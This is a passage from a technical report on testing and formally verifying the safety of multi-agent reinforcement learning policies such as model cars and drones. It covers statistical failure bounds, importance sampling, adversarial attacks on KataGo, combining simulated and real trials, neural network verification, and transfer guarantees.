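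Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the cars in a run fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. With $k$ runs of $m$ cars, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 100 runs of five cars, this gives 500 when $\rho = 0$, 167 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 when $\rho = 1$. With no recorded failures, $\rho$ can't be estimated, so the safe choice is to count runs rather than cars. Time steps within a run shouldn't be counted as separate trials either, because each step starts from the state the previous one produced.

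Separate runs may also be related. If all 27 laboratory runs of the model cars had been free of failures, counting each run as a separate trial would give an upper bound of 10.5% on the failure rate. But the three repetitions of each test share a policy and a starting arrangement. If they always turn out alike, there are only nine separate trials, and the bound rises to 28%. For predicting how the next policy from the same training program will behave, the tester has only three trained policies as evidence. In the worst case, where all runs of a policy turn out alike, the bound is 63%.

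However many runs a test includes, its bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Suppose the camera lags in 1% of runs under the test conditions, and the team fails in all of those runs and no others. Its failure rate is then 1%, which is about the highest rate that 299 runs without a failure can't rule out. If the camera lags in 20% of runs in the target setting, the same team will fail in 20% of runs there. If the camera never lags in the test, the test puts no bound on the failure rate when it does lag. An operator can draw test conditions at random from records of the target setting, so that the bound applies to that setting as it was when recorded.

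### Making rare failures common

Most random trials of a good policy are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The tester draws scenarios $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from $q$ and estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat{\mu}_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}_F(X_i)\,\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}$$

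where $\mathbb{I}_F$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio $p/q$ gives each failure less weight if the test made its scenario more common than it really is.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and the policy then crashes one time in five. Its crash rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. If the tester makes the car in front brake hard in half of all runs, 1,000 runs contain about 100 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra braking, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the true rate. The margin of error is plus or minus about a fifth of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need more than 500,000 runs to be as precise.

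This works only if the tester knows roughly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes whenever two cars reach a merge at exactly the same speed, which happens in one run out of 1,000. This raises the true crash rate sixfold, to about 0.12%. The test doesn't make this situation more common, so there is a 61% chance that, in 1,000 runs, it never occurs in a run without hard braking. In that case, the tester would most likely report a crash rate of about 0.02%, with a small margin of error.

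Testers use a surrogate model, a rough stand-in for the car under test, to decide which situations to make more common. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the car has unsafe states that its surrogate lacks. They combine several surrogates to cover more of these states and adjust the share of each as results come in.

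Estimates are also less reliable for long scenarios. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second scenario has 100 points at which the tester could change the odds of what the surrounding cars do. Each run is weighted by the product of the ratios at all the points the tester changed. With 100 ratios, the products vary so much that a handful of runs can determine the whole estimate. Both papers build on a method that changes the odds only at critical moments, such as when another car is about to pull in, and otherwise leaves them as they are in ordinary traffic.

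These methods test one automated car among simulated background traffic. To test a whole team, the tester would vary what the team doesn't control, such as starting positions, sensor delays and other road users. The surrogate would have to imitate the team's joint policy, including conflicts that arise only when three or more agents meet.

### Searching for failures

A tester who wants to find faults rather than estimate a failure rate can drop the weights and search for faults directly. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a method for testing single agents that distinguishes functional faults, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it scores badly. Avoiding one kind of fault often makes the other more likely. For example, a car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner and may score higher,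 so a tester who looks only for low scores could miss the fault.

STARLA uses an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of test episodes and recombines the promising ones into new episodes. To save simulation time, it groups similar states together and trains a model to predict which episodes are likely to contain a fault, then concentrates the search on those. Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and getting an underpowered car up a hill.

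These problems are small compared with those a team faces. The state of the cart and pole consists of four numbers, whereas the starting arrangement alone of five cars takes twenty, because each car has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed.

If a search for failures finds an episode that ends in a crash, that proves the policy can crash but doesn't show how often, because the search selects for bad episodes. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, and the best evidence on that comes from a board game.

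### Training an opponent: the case of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches many possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. With a few thousand visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

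In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo and had the adversary play against it, with the adversary learning only from its own moves. The adversary could feed positions into KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read the network's parameters. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more often.

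The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After blocking this with a hand-written rule, the researchers trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

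Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts can learn to use its ring trick, which also works against other leading programs. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, KataGo's creator explains that a rule of thumb for whether a surrounded group will survive works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Rings hardly ever appear in self-play, so the network got little training on the exception.

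KataGo's results against strong players could not have revealed this, because strong players don't build such rings either. The weakness was systematic and took little compute to find, but it barely affected KataGo's average results.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, Wu's own, starts a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research institute FAR.AI. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. After Wu added positions from these attacks to the training, a further adversary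 won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns to train against each other. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the defender's computing budget. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

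In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did rather poorly against that round's version of KataGo, which could have looked like a successful defence. But the last adversary beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Similarly, when an operator's adversary finds nothing, the reason may be that the attack is weak, not that the policy is strong.

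In the undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many variants to cover with examples. Its ordinary play remains very strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 after months of study, with a two-stone head start in every game. He said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently, even with that head start.

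The Go result shows that a policy with a high average score in situations like those in training can still fail almost every time in others. Teams of agents trained in self-play are open to the same problem. However, the 97% loss rate against an adversary is a poor estimate of how often a driving policy would fail in normal use, because highway traffic has no opponent searching for the policy's weaknesses. The failure rate there depends on how often ordinary traffic happens to produce the situations the policy can't handle.

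The method can also be applied to driving. A tester can freeze the policies of a team of cars and train one extra car, or a replacement for one of the team, to make the others collide. The tester has to restrict what this adversary may do, since a car that is free to ram the others will always succeed and reveal nothing about their policies. In Go, the rules provide this limit. On a road, the tester could restrict the adversary to legal maneuvers that real drivers are known to make, and ignore collisions that it causes directly.

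### Combining simulated and real trials

A failure in a simulator is worth investigating, because it may come from a real fault in the policy or from an error in the simulator. A few physical trials of the same situation can usually show which. A clean record in a simulator is weaker evidence, since it covers only the physics and the partners that the simulator contains. Testers also cannot correct simulated failure rates by a fixed factor. The model cars collided twelve times as often in reality as in simulation, but that ratio is specific to those policies, on that map, with three cars.

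What a tester can do is measure the simulator's error with a few real trials and use many simulated ones for the rest. The statistical idea is the control variate, which Yang, Sun and colleagues use with surrogate models. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the real team fails in scenario $x$, and $h(x)$ be 1 if the simulated team does. The tester runs $N$ scenarios in simulation only, and another $n$ both in simulation and in reality. The estimate of the real failure rate is

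$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h(X'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(X_i) - h(X_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the failure rate in simulation, and the second corrects it. Suppose the team fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 matched pairs, the real and simulated teams both fail in 4 scenarios, only the real team fails in 3, and only the simulated team fails in 1. The real team therefore fails 7 times and the simulated team 5, so the correction is (7 − 5)/100, or 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 6%. Its standard error is 2.0 points, against 2.6 points for the 100 real runs alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 60 more real runs.

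The gain depends on whether the two versions fail in the same scenarios. If they had failed just as often but never in the same scenarios, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, worse than with no simulator. A tester can guard against this by multiplying $h$ by a coefficient in both terms and fitting the coefficient to the pairs, so that a useless simulator gets a coefficient near zero. Yang, Sun and colleagues fit many such coefficients to their test results and needed about a tenth as many tests as with importance sampling alone. The cars they tested were also simulated, so the gain with real vehicles could differ. Prediction-powered inference, a recent family of statistical methods, uses the same kind of correction to combine many machine predictions with a few real measurements.

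Rare failures set a limit to the savings. A real failure either has a counterpart in the simulator or it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, clean simulation})$$

Only matched pairs can narrow down the second term on the right, because more simulation narrows down only the first. If 100 pairs contain no failure that the simulator missed, the 3/n rule puts the second term below 3%, and a million more simulated runs would not change that bound.

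The model-car benchmark suits such a comparison because it used matched starting positions in all three environments. There were about four collisions in the training simulator, 24 in the digital twin and 50 in the laboratory. More than nine in ten of the laboratory collisions therefore had no counterpart in the training simulator, and the digital twin could have matched at most about half of them.

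## What can be proved about a team of neural networks?

For one small network making one decision, software can often prove within seconds or minutes that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Proving properties of a team acting over time is much harder, and researchers usually do it by replacing the networks, the physics or the other agents with something simpler. They then have to show that the real system behaves like the simplified one.

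### One decision by one network

The simplest proofs leave out time and other agents. They concern a network $f$, a set $X$ of possible inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The network violates the property if any input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$:

$$\text{violation} \iff \exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. $X$ contains the sensor readings for that situation, with a margin for noise, and $Y$ contains every output in which "forward" scores higher than "left" and "right".

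A toy network shows how such a proof works. Suppose a model car follows another one, and its network receives the gap $g$ in metres and the car's own speed $v$ in metres per second. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2v - g), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; g + v - 0.5), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

and the car brakes if $s$ is above zero. The developer wants to prove that the car brakes whenever the gap is between 0.2 and 0.4 m and the speed is between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s. That range contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all.

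Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The smallest possible $h_1$ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, at the lowest speed and widest gap. The largest possible $h_2$ is 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.9, at the highest speed and widest gap. The score $s$ therefore can't fall below 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

| Speed range (m/s) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
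| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.3 |

A lower limit of −0.1 doesn't show whether the property holds. The limit is calculated using a speed of 0.6 for $h_1$ and 1.0 for $h_2$, but a car has only one speed at a time, and the true minimum is 0.3. Splitting the speed range in half reduces this mismatch enough to make the lower limit on $s$ positive in both halves, which proves the property for the whole range. If $X$ also included gaps of up to 0.6 m, the property would be false, and no amount of splitting could prove it. A car with a gap of 0.6 m and a speed of 0.6 m/s gets a score of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and doesn't brake.

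Cutting the input ranges takes far more computation when there are many inputs. The model-car policy from the earlier sections takes 32 numbers as input, and halving each one's range once produces about 4.3 billion boxes. Modern tools use tighter bounds than these intervals and choose their cuts carefully. Some split on the network's units instead of its inputs, treating each unit's zero and non-zero cases separately. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

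Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they give certainty or a probability, whether they look at one decision or a whole run, and how strong the guarantee is. A sound method never certifies an unsafe network as safe, and a complete one always produces an answer given enough time. Most of the tools in their table analyse single decisions, and only three entries cover whole runs. The tools for single networks are mature enough to have an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. There are no standard benchmarks yet for whole runs, according to the survey.

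### Mapping the dangerous inputs

An "unsafe" verdict alone could mean that the network fails on one unusual input or on half the range. Enumeration methods instead look for all the inputs that lead to a given output. *PREMAP* (2024) explains that doing this exactly requires dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear, and there can be very many of these regions.

The survey's timings come from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a probabilistic method called RF-ProVe. The experiment used a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and mapped the region of inputs for which a network gives one particular advisory out of nine. An exact method took 6,352 seconds on average, while RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of this region. The survey calls it the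 unsafe region, but it includes these inputs whether or not the advisory leads to a collision.

RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on random inputs to divide the input space into boxes. It keeps a box only if about 1,380 random inputs from it all produce the output in question. This gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box produces that output, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials in the previous section. In the experiment, only 0.06% of the mapped region was wrong.

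Tolerating these errors accounts for the smaller part of the speed-up. PREMAP, whose map contains no wrong inputs, covered 90.8% of the same region in 12.8 seconds. Covering only nine tenths of the region therefore made the calculation about 500 times faster, and allowing a few errors made it about 40 times faster again. On a harder flight-control task, which the exact method can't handle at all, tolerating errors helped more. PREMAP had covered only 78.7% after 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds.

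Mapping nine tenths of the safe inputs can be enough, because the operator can confine the policy to the mapped part and lose only some flexibility. Mapping nine tenths of the dangerous inputs may not be enough, because the map omits the remaining tenth.

### Proofs over whole runs

A network can satisfy every property its developers thought of for individual decisions and still cause a crash. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid an intruder, and updates its advice every second. Engineers compressed its large rule table into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard test for verification tools. One popular property is that the system advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. But the turn may come too late, or the next piece of advice may reverse it.

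A proof about whole runs needs a model of the physics as well as the network. The usual method starts from the set $R_0$ of all permitted starting states and computes a set $R_1$ that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then $R_2$, and so on. The system is safe if none of these sets contains a collision. Each set has to be a little too large, as the score range was in the toy example, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the range of possible positions 5% too wide, an uncertainty of 1 cm would grow to more than 170 m after 200 steps, which is twenty seconds of driving for the model cars. The tool can prevent this by cutting the sets into smaller pieces, but then it must track more pieces at every step.

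In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead started from all possible near-collisions, divided them into about 1.27 million groups, and traced each group back in time to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. To make this feasible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network received them, so they could run the network on every grid value. They also assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight.

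Even under these assumptions, the search found collisions within a minute, and collisions also happened without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Their proof for that range took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, slightly below the range, the original system could still allow a collision.

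None of 300 million random simulations run under matching assumptions, half of them with both aircraft at the same altitude, produced a collision with the aircraft's own speed above 452 feet per second. An operator who relied on these simulations might have set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second, and the aircraft would still have been at risk at almost twice that speed. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator who wants to rely on it has to fly that version.

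### Calculating the chance of failure

Many policies can't guarantee zero collisions, because their environment or their own choice of actions is partly random. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can calculate the probability of a bad event, for example that a collision ever occurs, without sampling individual runs. It needs a finite list of states and the probability of every move between them.

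Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build such a list for a trained network. They start from the initial state, ask the network how likely it is to choose each action, and combine this with the environment's own probabilities:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the worked example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a particular state with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.06 to the chance of moving there. The method repeats this calculation for every state the policy can reach. Because it runs the network without analysing its interior, the network can be any size.

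One of their results shows why the model has to match the policy as the operator will run it. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The chance of ever colliding was 0 if the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 if it drew actions at random according to its own probabilities, as it had in training. The property had no time limit, so a small chance of a wrong move at each step was probably enough to make a collision certain eventually.

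The method works only for policies without memory and for environments with a finite number of states. Even a small grid with one agent and two moving obstacles took 22 minutes.

### Every agent multiplies the states

A single drone on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible positions. Five drones have $400^5$, or about ten trillion, joint positions, and seven have more than a billion billion, not counting speeds or messages. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) describes a task in which robots collect flags from a building with security cameras. The task has about 15,000 states with one robot and about 820 million with three.

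The remedy is to group states in an abstract model that tracks the robots by room instead of by cell. Certain statements about probabilities provably carry over from this model to the full one.

Another way to reduce the work is to check two agents at a time. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) computes the relative positions from which two vehicles, each controlled by its own network, could collide. If the vehicles have already collided in all of these positions, then two vehicles that don't start in a collision can't collide. The method handles larger teams by checking the pairs in parallel. But a third agent can change how a pair behaves, so a proof about two agents covers a larger team only if it allows for everything the others could make those two do.

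If all agents are copies of one design, a proof may cover any number of them. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) studies such teams, with team size as a parameter of the model. The agents use a neural network only for perception, and conventional code chooses their actions, so the method doesn't apply directly to policies whose networks choose the actions. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) deals with several agents that have memory and act in an uncertain environment, but it requires a piecewise-linear model of the whole system.

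### Safe one at a time, unsafe together

The most direct way to avoid the joint states is to check each agent separately. For teams that share a goal, the survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a team as violating a property if at least one agent, with some memory it could really have, chooses an output forbidden for that agent, so the team passes if every agent passes its own check.

Checking each policy separately can miss a collision. For example, two cars approach a crossing from different roads, and each may enter if the crossing is empty. They arrive at the same moment, both find it empty, and both enter, so they collide. A check of either policy alone finds nothing wrong, because entering is safe if the other car waits.

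The forbidden thing here is a combination of actions. If $A_i$ is the set of actions that agent $i$'s own check permits in a given situation, checking agents separately guarantees safety when every combination of permitted actions is safe:

$$A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n \subseteq \text{Safe}$$

At the crossing, each car may go or wait, so the combinations include both going. Forbidding "go" to both cars would be safe, but neither would ever cross. A right-of-way rule works better. If a car must wait whenever another is coming from its right, only one of the two may go, and all remaining combinations are safe. Separate proofs that each car obeys the rule then add up to a proof for the pair, provided that each car can reliably detect the other. (With four cars, one on each road, everybody waits forever, which is safe but not much use.)

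Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when checking agents individually is enough to guarantee a team's safety. Their definition suits tasks where what each agent should do does not depend on what the others choose. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) applies it to two robots that must push a box together. Each robot passes if it pushes whenever it stands in front of the box.

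These robots have memory, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. Marzari and Marchesini therefore sample memory states and estimate the share that leads to a wrong action. Most memory states that a computer can generate never occur in practice, so they filter those out with a classifier trained on states recorded during the robots' training. In a small navigation task, the filter lowered the estimated failure rate from 23.9% to 1.4%, in line with an exact calculation.

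For the box-pushing robots, the estimate was about 1.2% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.7% on a 20 × 20 grid, but the stated margins of error are larger than the estimates, at 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points. Under this definition, the result for a team is also the failure rate of its worst agent. But either robot can spoil the joint push, so the push can fail up to twice as often as the worse robot does. In a team of ten where every agent must do its part, if each agent fails 1% of the time, the team could fail up to 10% of the time.

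### Five drones, from networks to a verdict

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, check for collisions between pairs of drones, which avoids the problem at the crossing. In their simulation, three to seven drones look for three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays put, and it can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells. A run lasts up to 200 steps.

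Farooq and Iqbal first copied each drone's network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They trained the trees to imitate 100,000 recorded decisions. A tree given only the 14 numbers that the network receives chose the same action 78.2% of the time. The researchers then designed 50 features for the trees, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. With these, agreement rose to 97.9% for a team of five, measured on 20,000 decisions kept out of training. Each tree has about 1,800 questions.

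Next, a program translates the trees into PRISM's language. PRISM needs whole numbers, so a test such as "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?". The model has two sources of randomness. The drones start in random cells, each equally likely, and at every step a drone occasionally takes an action other than the one its tree gives. Farooq and Iqbal set the rate of these deviations by how often each branch's action differed from the network's.

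The full model would be far too large, so they check two drones at a time and add up the results:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

This inequality holds whether or not the collisions are independent, because the sum includes every run with a collision and counts a run with two colliding pairs twice. The two drones still react to the rest of the team, so the pair model replaces the other drones with simple stand-ins that move at random. The probabilities of their moves depend on a drone's rough position, its number of neighbours and their distance. Farooq and Iqbal estimated these probabilities from 1,000 more simulated runs.

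| Drones | Pairs | Tree matches network | Summed collision risk per run | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 0.12% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 0.41% | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For three drones, PRISM could also analyze the whole team at once. The result was 0.10%, so adding up the pairs lost little precision. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the team size, so ten drones would take about eleven hours.

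With five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 properties, including all five about safety. The collision risk was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two properties they failed concerned performance. The drones found all three targets in 43.8% of runs, below the 50% threshold, and they divided up the work less often than required.

Finally, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with those for the trees.

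| Property | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| A drone leaves the area | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| All drones keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| Drones find all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |

The differences are larger than the margins of error, so the trees do behave differently from the networks. The trees were slightly worse on all three safety properties, so the estimates err on the side of caution here, but the method does not guarantee this.

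### Where the drone proof has gaps

Farooq and Iqbal also derive a mathematical link between tree and network. If they disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions and a run has $H$ steps, then

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

The formula makes the worst-case assumption that any single disagreement could cause a collision. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 4.2 excludes no possible value, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. Five drones create five times as many chances for a disagreement, which raises the limit for the team to about 21. To guarantee a collision risk below 1% with this formula, the trees would have to match the networks in about 99.9993% of decisions.

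Most disagreements are evidently harmless. According to Farooq and Iqbal, only 7% of them happen when another drone is within two cells, and they think this explains why the collision figures agree so well. But at a 2.1% disagreement rate, a full-length run of 200 steps with five drones would still have about 1.5 disagreements within that range. These rarely cause a collision in simulation, but that could change in a more crowded space.

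The case for the original networks therefore rests on the 10,000 simulated episodes, which alone put the collision risk at no more than about 0.3%, well under the limit. Model checking would add more for events too rare to show up in 10,000 runs, but for such events a tree that differs from the network in one decision out of fifty is a poor substitute. An operator could avoid this mismatch by flying the drones with the trees instead of the networks. In the model, that would reduce the share of runs in which the drones find all three targets from about 48% to 44%, which may be acceptable.

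The stand-ins for the other drones are a separate weakness. When Farooq and Iqbal repeated the calculation with half the calibration data, the collision risk shifted by 0.08 percentage points. They take this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven to get 1.68 points. Adding that to 0.41% gives about 2.1%, which is over the 1% limit, though they write that the total is still well below it.

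The 0.08 may be the wrong number to multiply, because it seems to describe the shift in the team's total risk and is about twice the highest risk of any single pair, 0.042%. If so, the true error could be much smaller than 1.68 points. But the paper establishes no upper limit on this error, since a shift seen in one experiment isn't a worst case. For seven drones to stay under 1%, the error per pair would have to average less than 0.028 points.

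For future work, Farooq and Iqbal propose a sounder approach in which PRISM uses a range for each estimated probability instead of a single value. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. If the figure for seven drones rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.1%, just over the limit. Adding up the figures for each pair also becomes a problem as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair the sum is 1.35%. This is over the limit, although the paper describes it as approaching the limit, so the method couldn't approve a ten-drone team even if the team were safe.

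In the model, a collision occurs only when two drones occupy the same cell, so two neighbours that swap cells don't collide, even though they would meet halfway. Such swaps may account for some of the 2.8% of runs in which drones come closer than the minimum distance.

The 1% limit has little support. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), whose stated purpose is to alert pilots to the hazards of midair collisions. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), advises pilots on how to look out for other aircraft and sets no probability limit for drones. Even at the 0.3% that the trees achieved, an operator who flies ten missions a day would have about one collision a month.

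### What to recheck in a new setting

The drone result assumes that every starting cell is equally likely. If the operator launches all five drones from one pad, they begin side by side, which almost never happens with random placement. Farooq and Iqbal point out that clustered starts could change the safety figures, and that a user can put other starting positions into the PRISM model without training new trees. But the 97.9% agreement and the behaviour of the stand-ins both come from runs with scattered starts, so the operator should also measure them again with the drones starting from the pad.

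For other changes, the operator has to recheck whatever the proof relied on. A proof about a single decision remains true as long as the network is the same, but the operator has to check that real inputs still fall within the range $X$ and that the property still protects people. The toy car provably brakes at gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 m, but if the real motors respond late, it may have to start braking at 0.6 m, where the property fails.

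Proofs about whole runs also depend on the physics. The operator has to put the new delays, speeds and sensor errors into the model and redo the proof, unless a bound on the difference between the two settings shows that the old result still holds. Even small changes can matter. For ACAS Xu, a proof of safety held at a speed of 1,000 feet per second, but at 964 feet per second the aircraft could collide.

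New partners invalidate any model of how the other agents behave, including the stand-ins. A larger team adds pairs to the sum and changes the risk of each pair, because the drones have more neighbours to react to. For policies with memory, a new setting can produce histories that never arose in training, and a filter like Marzari and Marchesini's could wrongly discard them as impossible.

Repeating the calculation for five drones takes less than an hour of computing. Most of the effort goes into measuring the target setting well enough to model it and testing whether the real policies behave there as the model predicts.

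## When does a safety guarantee carry over to the new setting?

A transfer guarantee is a theorem that limits the risk in the target setting, given safety in the source setting and an assumption about how the two differ. An operator who has a proof or a test record from the source setting can use such a theorem to avoid repeating some of that work for each new setting.

A guarantee can carry over if we assume that the new setting comes from the same distribution as the source settings. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that runs a fixed policy on a sample of tasks and derives, with high confidence, how well it will do on a new task from the same distribution. This would suit a company that has tested its robots in thirty of its warehouses, chosen at random, and wants to use them in the rest. The paper leaves to future work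 the move from a simulator to a real warehouse, where the two settings don't come from the same distribution.

Otherwise, the theorem needs a limit on the difference between the two settings. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) contains a simple version for a single agent. During training, the policy keeps its expected cost within a budget $d$, where cost is a running count of bad events such as collisions. The target has hidden properties, such as friction, which the system has to estimate. The expected cost in the target is then at most

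$$d + L_c\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the expected error of the estimate and $L_c$ is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. Real data can make $\epsilon$ smaller. $L_c$ is harder to pin down and can be very large near obstacles.

### Caution where simulators disagree

A policy trained with randomised physics (domain randomisation) can keep its average cost within budget in simulation but exceed the budget in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, shown here with illustrative numbers. A robot can take a fast route or a slow one. In every simulator, the fast route fails 55% of the time and the slow one 50%. In reality, both failure rates are five percentage points higher. If the budget allows 55%, training picks the fast route, which fails 60% of the time in reality, even though the slow route would have met the budget.

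The paper also derives a limit on the real cost of any policy $\pi$:

$$C_{real}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\left[C_{sim}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s,a)\right]$$

$D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$. The formula resembles the one for the IDEA vehicles, but here the error is averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. A policy that avoids situations the simulators model badly can therefore have a lower limit.

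Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a stand-in. At each training step, $n$ simulators with different physics each predict the next state. The spread of their predictions, $v(s,a)$, is the variance of each component of the state, added up over all components. Training then uses the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

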